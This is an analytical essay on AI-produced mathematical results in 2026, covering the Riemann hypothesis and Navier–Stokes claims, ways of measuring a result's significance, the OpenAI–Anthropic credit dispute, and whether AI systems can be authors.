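A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis can use it immediately. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev conjectured that primes with remainder 3 on division by 4 outweigh those with remainder 1 when a certain formula gives larger primes less weight. Below 100, for example, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Hardy, Littlewood and Landau showed that his conjecture is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for $L(s,\chi_4)$. Alpöge's theorems cover that function, so Chebyshev's conjecture is true and needs no further proof. Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, uses the same case of the hypothesis to prove one conjecture from 1988 and disprove another.

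This works only for results that assume what Alpöge proved. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that if the Riemann hypothesis holds for a broader family of functions, then infinitely many primes *p* have the longest possible repeating block in the decimal for 1/*p*, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does. His result remains conditional. Alpöge expects his method to extend to that broader family. To test this by hand, number theorists would need to know which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet *L*-functions.

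An earlier result shows what mathematicians can do once they have a method. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros are on the critical line, up from slightly more than 5/12. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of asking Claude about the Riemann hypothesis itself. The two mathematicians examined the argument, and others soon built on it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement by Knausgård from October. In November, Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gave another proof based on older papers and asked whether people could have combined those papers' methods 26 years before Claude.

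The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the August figure obsolete, since all the zeros in the strip are now known to be on the line. The August method also shows that more than two thirds of them are *simple*, meaning that they are not repeated roots, and the Riemann hypothesis does not settle whether all of them are. In 2013 Bui and Heath-Brown proved that at least 19/27 of the zeros, about 70.4%, are simple if the hypothesis is true. Their result now holds unconditionally, and it is higher than Knausgård's 67.35%. The August papers provide methods that mathematicians can already use to try to improve on it.

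Claude helped rewrite all of the November proof within five days, so someone could use a similar system to try extending the Lean code to Hooley's functions before any person understands why (M) is true.

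## How can the significance of a result be measured?

The Riemann hypothesis is clearly significant, even without a formula to measure it, because thousands of published results have assumed it. The significance of most AI results is harder to assess. OpenAI's October release alone covers 372 problems from across mathematics, and few people could judge more than a handful of them.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure significance, because a trivial paper adds as much to the total as a great one. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported in its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* that new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. People are evidently writing much more with AI. Five other measures are meant to distinguish great papers from trivial ones.

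### How often papers mention a problem

One way to weight a solution is by how much mathematicians had discussed the problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had a solution by early December. AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

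Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year. Part of this gap could come from the method. Recent papers may no longer mention a problem solved in 1995 in their introductions, so a ranking that leans on them would miss some older successes. But this can hardly explain the whole gap, because even if the count had missed nine out of ten earlier solutions, the 2026 rate would still be more than six times the earlier one.

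djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was about a fifth too, so refutations do not explain the surge.

Counting mentions gives equal weight to very different kinds of mention. A paper that assumes the Riemann hypothesis in its main theorem counts the same as one that names a famous conjecture in its first paragraph to attract readers. The count also favors large fields, which produce more papers, and conjectures with distinctive names, which are easy to search for. A question that specialists discuss mainly in conversation may hardly appear.

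### Standing lists of problems

A list that a mathematician drew up years ago avoids some of this, because the compiler chose each entry for its interest and could not have known what AI would solve. METR counted the solutions on five such lists as of August 2026:

| List | Entries | Resolved | Resolved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting subquestions | 12 | 0 |
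| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The Open Problems Project, on computational geometry | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems (since 2018) | 101 | 16, one of them only in part | 2 |

The AI result on Smale's list is the Jacobian counterexample. Green's list, which is mostly about number theory and combinatorics, is the best baseline. Mathematicians solved 13 of its problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Three more solutions followed in the next eight months. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled problem 44, OpenAI's Astra answered half of problem 100 by constructing a non-sofic group, and Ma, Tang and Xu settled problem 90.

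At the old rate, eight months would produce about 1.2 solutions on average, and three or more would appear by chance about one time in eight. METR therefore called the lists only weak evidence that mathematics was speeding up.

By December, solutions to the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem had raised the number of solved Millennium Prize problems from one to at least three out of seven, and the number of solved problems on Smale's list from five to at least seven out of eighteen. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's list, so adding up the three lists would count these two theorems as five solutions.

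Short lists also leave out many problems. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is on none of those three, so the exotic spheres don't count toward their totals. Nine of the 28 entries on Hilbert's list are also too vague to score, disputed or only partly resolved.

Longer lists of problems have less reliable records. METR dated solutions to the Erdős problems by the year of the paper cited on Thomas Bloom's website, although Bloom had warned against doing so. The number of solutions then appeared to jump in 2024, which METR could not explain, and again in 2026. Bloom's own judgement may be more useful. In April 2026 he posted a list of the ten Erdős problems he considered most important, including the unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved the next month.

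### Comparisons by language models

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has a much broader scope because it uses language models instead of people as judges. For the October 6 edition, models compared pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273 and judged which was more important. The criteria include what a solution would change, how central the problem is to its field, how far it reaches into other fields, how famous it is, and whether it has scientific or practical uses.

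A statistical model then combines the judgements into one ranking. In the usual method, each problem has a score *s*, and the chance that a judge prefers problem A to problem B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two problems with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a comparison, and a problem with a lead of 2 has about an 88% chance. A computer looks for the scores that best fit all the comparisons, so it can rank two problems that no judge compared directly. ProofAtlas gives OpenAI and Claude models a weight of 1, GLM models 0.95 and DeepSeek models 0.90, and describes these weights as its own modelling choices.

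To estimate how uncertain each rank is, ProofAtlas refitted its ranking model 1,000 times on resampled comparisons. This shows whether the judgements are consistent, but not whether they are right. The models that made them learned from much the same literature, so if that literature overrates a problem, they will probably all overrate it, and more comparisons would not reveal the mistake. Fame is also one of the criteria, so agreement between this ranking and a count of mentions is a weak independent check on either.

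The ranking does help with a release too large for anyone to read. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 problems. About three quarters of the 372 problems in the release were not in the top 500.

### Grades from experts

Mathematicians can take account of things that a ranking of this kind may miss, such as whether a question would interest anyone outside its subfield. Epoch AI uses four tiers for its collection of open problems:

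- A *moderately interesting* problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme.
- A *solid result* is one that a strong researcher would be happy to produce as typical work, though few people outside the subfield would pay attention.
- A *major advance* would get the attention of the typical researcher in a broad area such as number theory, who would probably learn at least the outline of the solution.
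- A *breakthrough* is something the typical mathematician in any area would want to know about, and a candidate for one of the best results of the year.

When a problem seemed to fit more than one tier, Epoch AI chose the lower one, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it. On July 31, it still removed a solved problem from the collection, the conjecture of Brian and Larson that GPT-5.4 Pro had proved. The conjecture had been in the lowest tier, but Epoch decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough. In March, Epoch had removed another problem, which had an AI-generated solution, because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right.

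The conjecture came from a 2019 paper, so it was too recent to meet the published definition of the lowest tier. Hindsight may also have made it look less interesting. A question that two specialists failed to answer can seem less important once several language models can answer it, even though the answer matters as much as before. If that happened here, the board was partly grading difficulty.

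Experts also disagree with one another. Bloom, who is on the three-member editorial board, writes in his commentary for Epoch AI that tastes differ widely among mathematicians and within the board. He expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems were included.

#### Aletheia's scale

Epoch's tiers grade a problem before anyone solves it. Feng and colleagues proposed a scale for finished results in their paper on Aletheia, modelled on the official levels for self-driving cars. It grades significance with a number and autonomy with a letter. The numbers are:

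| Level | Name | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or as a doctoral exercise | Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 652 |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but not enough for a research paper | Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal | Aletheia's calculation of eigenweights |
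| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the five top general journals | None of Aletheia's results |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Important and influential for a generation | The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

H means people produced the core mathematics and AI did at most minor work, such as a literature search or a routine proof. C means people and AI both made essential contributions. A means AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. If talking to a model only inspires a mathematician, the result is still an H, even if the research would not have happened otherwise.

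Problem 1051 shows why two grades are useful. It asks whether certain rapidly converging series always add up to an irrational number. Aletheia solved it alone, earning a grade of A1. Mathematicians then extended the theorem and asked Deep Think for an interesting generalisation. Deep Think suggested one with a rough argument, and the mathematicians weakened the assumptions, completed the proof and found examples showing that the results could not be improved. Feng and colleagues gave the resulting paper a C2 because the work was more significant but less autonomous than Aletheia's solution.

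The middle of the scale is very coarse. Level 2 includes the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential, because Feng and colleagues did not want to rank human work. They warn that an A2 rating does not mean AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

Level 3 has a different problem because it depends on journals. Nearly all mathematicians agree on which five are best, but refereeing typically takes more than a year. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to this standard. By December there were several obvious candidates, but most were too recent to have been through a journal, and Alpöge's release did not include a paper to submit.

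### What people do with the result

Mathematicians can also wait and see whether anyone uses a result. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of the unit-distance disproof, related techniques had solved other important problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful in another way, by completing the proofs of theorems that assume it.

Later use can also change the value of older work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which is to replace a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave in the long run. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. In October, OpenAI's model used the trick on two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. This made his method more significant, although its correctness, novelty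 and difficulty had not changed.

Citations are the easiest kind of use to count, but AI also makes them easier to produce. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the October release cite the paper on the zero-free strip. Because all four come from the same company, they are weaker evidence of the paper's value than citations from four independent groups would be. Alpöge's theorems have since made the strip obsolete, but this does not lower the citation count. The part of the paper most likely to last is its new sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers are left after striking out multiples of various primes.

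Most later use requires someone to understand the result first. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical applications of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions could do many new things with them, some of practical value. AI systems could also reuse the ideas, so a method might become influential before any person had learned it. Either way, judging a result by its later use takes time, as it did with Szemerédi's theorem.

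### Where the measures disagree

The Riemann hypothesis, the unit-distance conjecture and Erdős problem 1051 are useful to compare because they differ so much in fame. The estimates below come from applying each measure's criteria to what mathematicians know about each problem.

| Measure | Riemann hypothesis | Unit-distance conjecture | Erdős problem 1051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in papers | At or near the top (estimate) | Moderate, mostly in one field (estimate) | Very few (estimate) |
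| Standing lists | Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium Prize list | Bloom's ten most important Erdős problems | The full Erdős list |
| Comparisons by language models | At or near the top (estimate) | Well below the Riemann hypothesis (estimate) | Outside the top 500 (estimate) |
| Experts' grades | Level 4 (estimate) | Level 3 (estimate) | Level 1 |
| Later use by December 2026 | Theorem used at once, but most of the method not yet understood | Related techniques solved other problems within days | Led to a research paper within about two months |

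The first four measures put the three results in the same order, but the last so far does not. Mathematicians can already do more with the method behind the unit-distance disproof than with the method behind the Riemann proof, although the Riemann hypothesis is a far more useful theorem. Problem 1051 ranks low on every measure of fame, but its solution led to a publishable paper, and many better-known problems may never lead to one.

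### Expected importance and the value of a proof

Mentions of a problem, its inclusion in lists, and rankings by language models all measure how valuable people expected a solution to be. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore get the same score whether it contained a revolutionary idea or a long calculation.

People can expect a solution to be valuable because they need the answer, as with the Riemann hypothesis, or because they expect the solution to require new ideas. Few results depended on Fermat's Last Theorem, but it had gone unproved for more than three centuries, so it was reasonable to expect a proof to bring new methods. Wiles's proof introduced methods that number theorists have built on ever since.

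The second expectation is a forecast, so it can be wrong. A proof may bring fewer new ideas than people hoped, or it may bring more, for example if one of its lemmas turns out to be useful in several fields.

AI probably makes these forecasts less reliable. Of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI's model tried, those that needed only an overlooked combination of known methods were presumably more likely to be among the 372 in the release than those that needed a new theory. But both kinds may have been equally famous, because nobody knew in advance which problems were which. On average, then, an AI solution that took little compute will contain fewer new ideas than the problem's fame suggests.

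The October strip result is a possible example. Leech and colleagues rated its significance and originality separately. They called its significance unprecedented but were much less sure of its originality, because apart from the new sieve the paper mainly makes two existing methods work together. They also quote the number theorist Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone would prove such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. An expert's surprise is some evidence that a proof is worth studying, but it does not show whether the idea will work elsewhere.

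### Five separate properties

Arguments about AI results often mix up five properties. *Correctness* is whether the proof is valid. *Novelty* is whether the result was missing from the literature. *Difficulty* is how much effort or ingenuity a solution takes. *Significance* is how much the result matters to mathematics. *Autonomy* is how much of the work the AI system did without human mathematical guidance.

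Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 397 was correct but not new, because it matched an old olympiad question. Its solution to problem 652 was correct, autonomous and apparently new, yet it is only Level 0. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, because failing to find an earlier solution doesn't prove that none exists.

How difficult a problem is depends on who is trying to solve it. One First Proof problem took people months of work but was not hard for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. When only people did research, the effort they put into a problem was at least some guide to its significance. A model that works through thousands of problems has not selected each one for its interest, so the computing time it spends on a problem shows little about whether the answer matters.

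Autonomy can be hard to judge. METR quotes Anthropic's account of how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. This was part of the work behind the August theorem on the zeros. METR warns that such a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

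Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty with a problem about whether the symmetries of some polynomial equation form exactly the finite group M₂₃. In August 2026 it marked the problem as solved by humans, because it was not clear that AI had supplied the core ideas. One of the solvers thought it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. The following month Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone. The label affects what the solution shows about AI, but not how significant the theorem is.

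## Whose result is it?

Giving the prover most of the credit was roughly fair when one person usually found the argument, checked it, explained it and took responsibility for it. With AI, more people and machines share these tasks. For the August theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, an Anthropic employee chose the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude found the result, offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman then worked out how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, produced the Lean version. There was little to argue about because everyone involved worked for the same company. The next month, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations led to a public dispute.

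### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. With constant density, taken as 1, they are:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

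The open problem was whether a smooth flow can blow up by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how a quantity can grow this way. If *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *y*², then *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and grows without bound as *t* approaches 1. The term (*u*·∇)*u* similarly multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space, so it could cause runaway growth too, but viscosity counteracts this by smoothing the flow.

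The Clay Mathematics Institute offers the million-dollar prize for the problem and accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under statements C and D, some smooth force can make a fluid blow up. A and C are about infinite space, while B and D are about space that repeats at regular intervals.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. Its core speeds up without limit, but the energy stays finite because the core also shrinks. For example, if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the core's kinetic energy halves.

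For any flow that blows up, one can rearrange the equation to find the force it needs. That force usually blows up too, which defeats the purpose. In OpenAI's flow, the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

This solves the problem as Clay wrote it. But Scientific American reports that many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force, and it is unclear whether the method can work without one.

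### How the agents found it

On September 1 OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they gave all the open ones to the internal model they had begun training in August. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave some groups statements A and B and others statements C and D.

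OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that these equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof in their prompts. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

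The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model writes. All the problems together used about 300 billion tokens. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, which is more than the prize.

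### The strategy came from Madrid

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the strategy behind the proof. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for blow-up, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa constructed it by hand from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow that needs only a smooth force, and together the layers blow up. By 2023 the pair had used this method to construct a solution that blows up for a version of the Euler equations, but the total force was too rough for the Clay problem.

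Adding infinitely many smooth things can easily produce a rough one. Each term of this sum is a smooth wave:

$$\cos x + \frac{\cos 4x}{2} + \frac{\cos 16x}{4} + \cdots$$

The total is so jagged that its graph has no slope at any point. For the Clay problem, somebody had to design the layers so that the force did not become jagged in this way.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been collaborating privately on the same obstacle for about a year, using Claude, Codex and other models. By August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They announced it just before midnight on September 7, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

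Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also credits Fan Zheng and notes that OpenAI's paper cites all three.

### What the two sides said

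Both sides agree that OpenAI started its work because of a rumour, which it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI accepts that they were first with the result on the Euler equations with an outside force, but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out the competing accounts of the private talks. Nobody independent has tested those accounts.

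Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed from authorship. Bubeck says he never asked for Alpöge to be removed from Alpöge's own work. According to Bubeck, the two sides had discussed having Buckmaster lead a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster and Bubeck may partly be describing the same proposal. Bubeck also made a remark about Buckmaster's career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had retracted the remark on the spot.

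Bubeck's first message to Alpöge described the proof as having "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's account partly supports both of them. Its staff did a good deal to manage the work by choosing the problems, moving the agents and passing ideas between groups. But Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they are unlikely to have supplied the mathematics.

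The most serious question is whether the agents benefited from unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of this work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. Buckmaster has said he does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

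Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, according to Scientific American. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could read the Madrid papers. It is also hard to say how much the rumour contributed. It contained no citable mathematics, but OpenAI might not have tried the problem that week without it.

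The dispute soon involved other mathematicians. On September 11, twenty-five Fields medallists signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports.

Most of the credit is easier to assign one task at a time:

| Task | Who did it for Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|
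| Choosing the problem | Fefferman and Clay posed it in this form, and OpenAI's staff decided to attempt it |
| Supplying earlier ideas | Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, building on decades of other work |
| Finding the argument | OpenAI's agents, with staff directing the search |
| Checking it | GPT-6 Astra wrote the formal proof, and Lean checked it |
| Explaining it | Largely still to be done |
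| Answering for it | OpenAI, the paper's named author |

OpenAI was willing to give away more than this table suggests. "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan," Bubeck wrote to Alpöge, when he believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had offered to suggest that they receive the prize. Buckmaster declined the offers, which could have made him lead author of a proof he had not found and had not yet read.

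### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. Another classic problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* towns. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent.

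In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The exponents fall to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead.

The theoretical effect is much larger, because many proofs that other problems are hard relied on these assumptions. For example, one paper the authors cite proves that there is no substantially faster way to compare two branching structures unless there is also one for finding shortest paths. Now that a substantially faster way to find shortest paths exists, the theorem is no longer evidence against a faster way to compare branching structures.

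Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Both already had a long record in the field. Vassilevska Williams, for instance, had co-written a paper on matching triangles in 2015, and the new proof works through triangles in networks. They are authors in the ordinary sense, even though the model found the original argument, because they improved both the theorem and its explanation and can answer readers who doubt a step. But the note matters because a hiring committee that saw only their names would misjudge who did what.

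### When two systems find the same proof

Suppose you are planning a dinner with 30 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to serve fish. Each guest names three conditions and will come if you meet at least one. Deciding whether you can satisfy everyone is an example of 3SAT, the logic puzzle behind the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The 30 decisions give about a billion combinations, and each further decision doubles that number.

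The running times of cleverer methods grow more slowly than this. According to the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, though, the time needed in the worst case must multiply by some fixed factor above 1 with each added decision. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis by one of its models, with a Lean proof. The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, because a running time such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would violate the hypothesis but still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

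Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input. Within days, researchers posted simpler proofs, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

Mathematicians normally give priority to whoever publishes first, which rewards people for sharing what they know. The rule also avoids relying on private records, such as dates in a company's logs, which are much harder for outsiders to check than a public release. By that rule, Anthropic's date of October 16 does not give it priority over a result that OpenAI had already published.

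Being first is now weaker evidence of how much the finder contributed. If either company had never tried the problem, the other would probably have produced the refutation at almost the same time. Mathematicians have admired both discoverers when two people found the same result simultaneously, but when two models trained on much the same literature agree, it suggests that much of what they needed was already in that literature. Students may learn more from the simpler proofs that people posted after both companies than from either company's proof.

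Racing for priority can also make the mathematics worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on a readable account of their Euler proof. They released the proof early because OpenAI had heard about their progress, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop".

### Will anyone receive the Riemann prize?

Nobody can win the prize for the Riemann hypothesis yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, then survive at least two years of examination and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge released code and a four-page note, so the two years have not started. If a journal published a full proof in January 2027, he would have to wait until at least January 2029. Clay can relax its publication requirements if experts advise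 that a solution is probably correct, but the two-year wait would still apply.

Clay can also divide the money. Its rules direct it to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and allow it to share the award with the people who had those insights. For Navier–Stokes, those people could be Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, particularly as OpenAI does not intend to claim that prize. If Clay cannot settle the attribution, it may award nothing. The rules allow "any person" without close ties to the institute to win, which seems to exclude Claude but not Alpöge.

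On December 3, Busan Ilbo's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026) relayed a BBC report that the organisers were still wondering where the Riemann prize money should go. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published the next day, the Clay Mathematics Institute called Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but it announced no award and said it looked forward to "a rigorous human understanding" of the result.

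The written rules require general acceptance, which Clay can judge from papers, conferences and other awards. The Lean community already has full confidence in the proof. The rules never mention understanding, but Clay's December statement describes acceptance as flowing from it. On this reading, a correct proof that nobody can explain would not be enough.

### Can an AI system be an author?

The best argument for listing an AI system as an author is accuracy. If a model found the decisive idea and only people appear on the paper, readers will assume those people found it. Readers also check a paper differently if they know a model wrote the argument, since models have characteristic faults such as invented references. If the authors name the exact version of the model, other researchers can test what it can do.

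The usual objection to naming an AI as an author is that authors must take responsibility for their work. They answer questions, correct mistakes and face consequences if they have been careless. For this reason, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author. A model also has no career to advance, so putting its name on a famous theorem would mainly benefit the company that sells it.

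This objection is hard to apply because it can also disqualify the people involved. Bubeck's team had no specialist in fluid dynamics, and Alpöge couldn't explain his proof of the Riemann hypothesis from beginning to end. If an author has to understand the whole argument, neither theorem had an author when it was published. OpenAI dealt with this by listing itself as the author. A company can withdraw a faulty paper, as OpenAI did in October, but a reader who gets stuck in the proof needs a person who understands it.

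If Lean has checked a proof, a human author no longer has to guarantee every step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, find the earlier work and make the argument readable. People can take responsibility for all of this without having found the proof. It therefore seems better to reserve authorship for them and to state in the paper exactly what the model did, perhaps with an autonomy grade like the one Feng and colleagues proposed. Readers would then learn more about the model's role than they would from seeing it listed as an author.

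### Ideas without a citation

Careful authorship would not solve the problem of uncredited ideas. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper cites the work behind its strategy, but the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture by an OpenAI model did not mention similar ideas already in the literature. A person who omits a source can often remember it when asked, whereas a model may have learned the idea in training with no record of its source. Searching for similar work after the proof is finished, as the Advisory Group recommends, can recover much of the missing credit if the earlier work is public.

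A search cannot find an unpublished draft. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the resulting question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians have always risked a colleague using an idea they shared, but that colleague would know whose idea it was.

TNW lists the facts that could settle the Navier–Stokes case: which OpenAI products and plans Buckmaster and Alpöge used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. If the data was not eligible, that would largely answer the question. If it was eligible, the logs would help less, because they could show what the agents read during those 88 hours but not what the model had learned beforehand.

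## How should the standard for a significant contribution change?

Knowing exactly what a model did doesn't settle how much the result should count. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Gowers described how the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research* quotes his verdict that it would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". A student would have needed a long time to read the earlier paper the result builds on, find that paper's weak points and adapt its techniques. The student would deserve credit for the chapter, but it is much less clear what credit anyone deserves for the model's version, even though the theorem is the same.

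### The argument from cheap proofs

Many proposals for a new standard rely on some version of this argument:

1. Mathematicians rewarded theorems as evidence that their authors understood something.
2. Theorems were good evidence because finding a proof required understanding.
3. AI systems can now find proofs that the people who run them do not understand.
4. Credit should therefore move from theorems to something else.

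Mathematicians did treat theorems as evidence of understanding. According to AGMAI, one of the field's most important norms is that authors understand the argument in their paper, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. But mathematicians also wanted to know the answers. After OpenAI's August release, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he deeply cared about the answers to these questions, even though the model had settled one he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. A machine's answer satisfies that wish to know as well as a person's does. So the argument applies only to the part of the credit that rewarded understanding, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

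Finding a proof usually required understanding, but a count of theorems was only a rough measure of it. Bessis says that the main theorem of his unpublished preprint was easy to prove. He had replaced the axioms of Garside theory, a small branch of algebra, with slightly more general ones, and he knew the theorem was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state. A count of theorems could also overstate understanding, as when Appel and Haken's calculation settled the four-colour theorem without explaining it.

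Whether AI breaks the link depends on the problem. Tao writes the usual claim about AI as a template in which some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. Gowers's experience confirms the claim for doctoral-level combinatorics. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 3% of the 68 hard Erdős conjectures, with one $300 attempt at each, so a person who proves one of the others still shows a great deal.

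A reader often can't tell whether the author used a model. Suppose half the applicants for a job understand their field deeply, and that before AI, 40% of them had a strong theorem, compared with 2% of the other applicants. An applicant with a strong theorem then had a 95% chance of having deep understanding. If AI raises the two figures to 80% and 60%, that chance falls to 57%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the change also hurts people who never use AI, since their theorems look the same as everyone else's.

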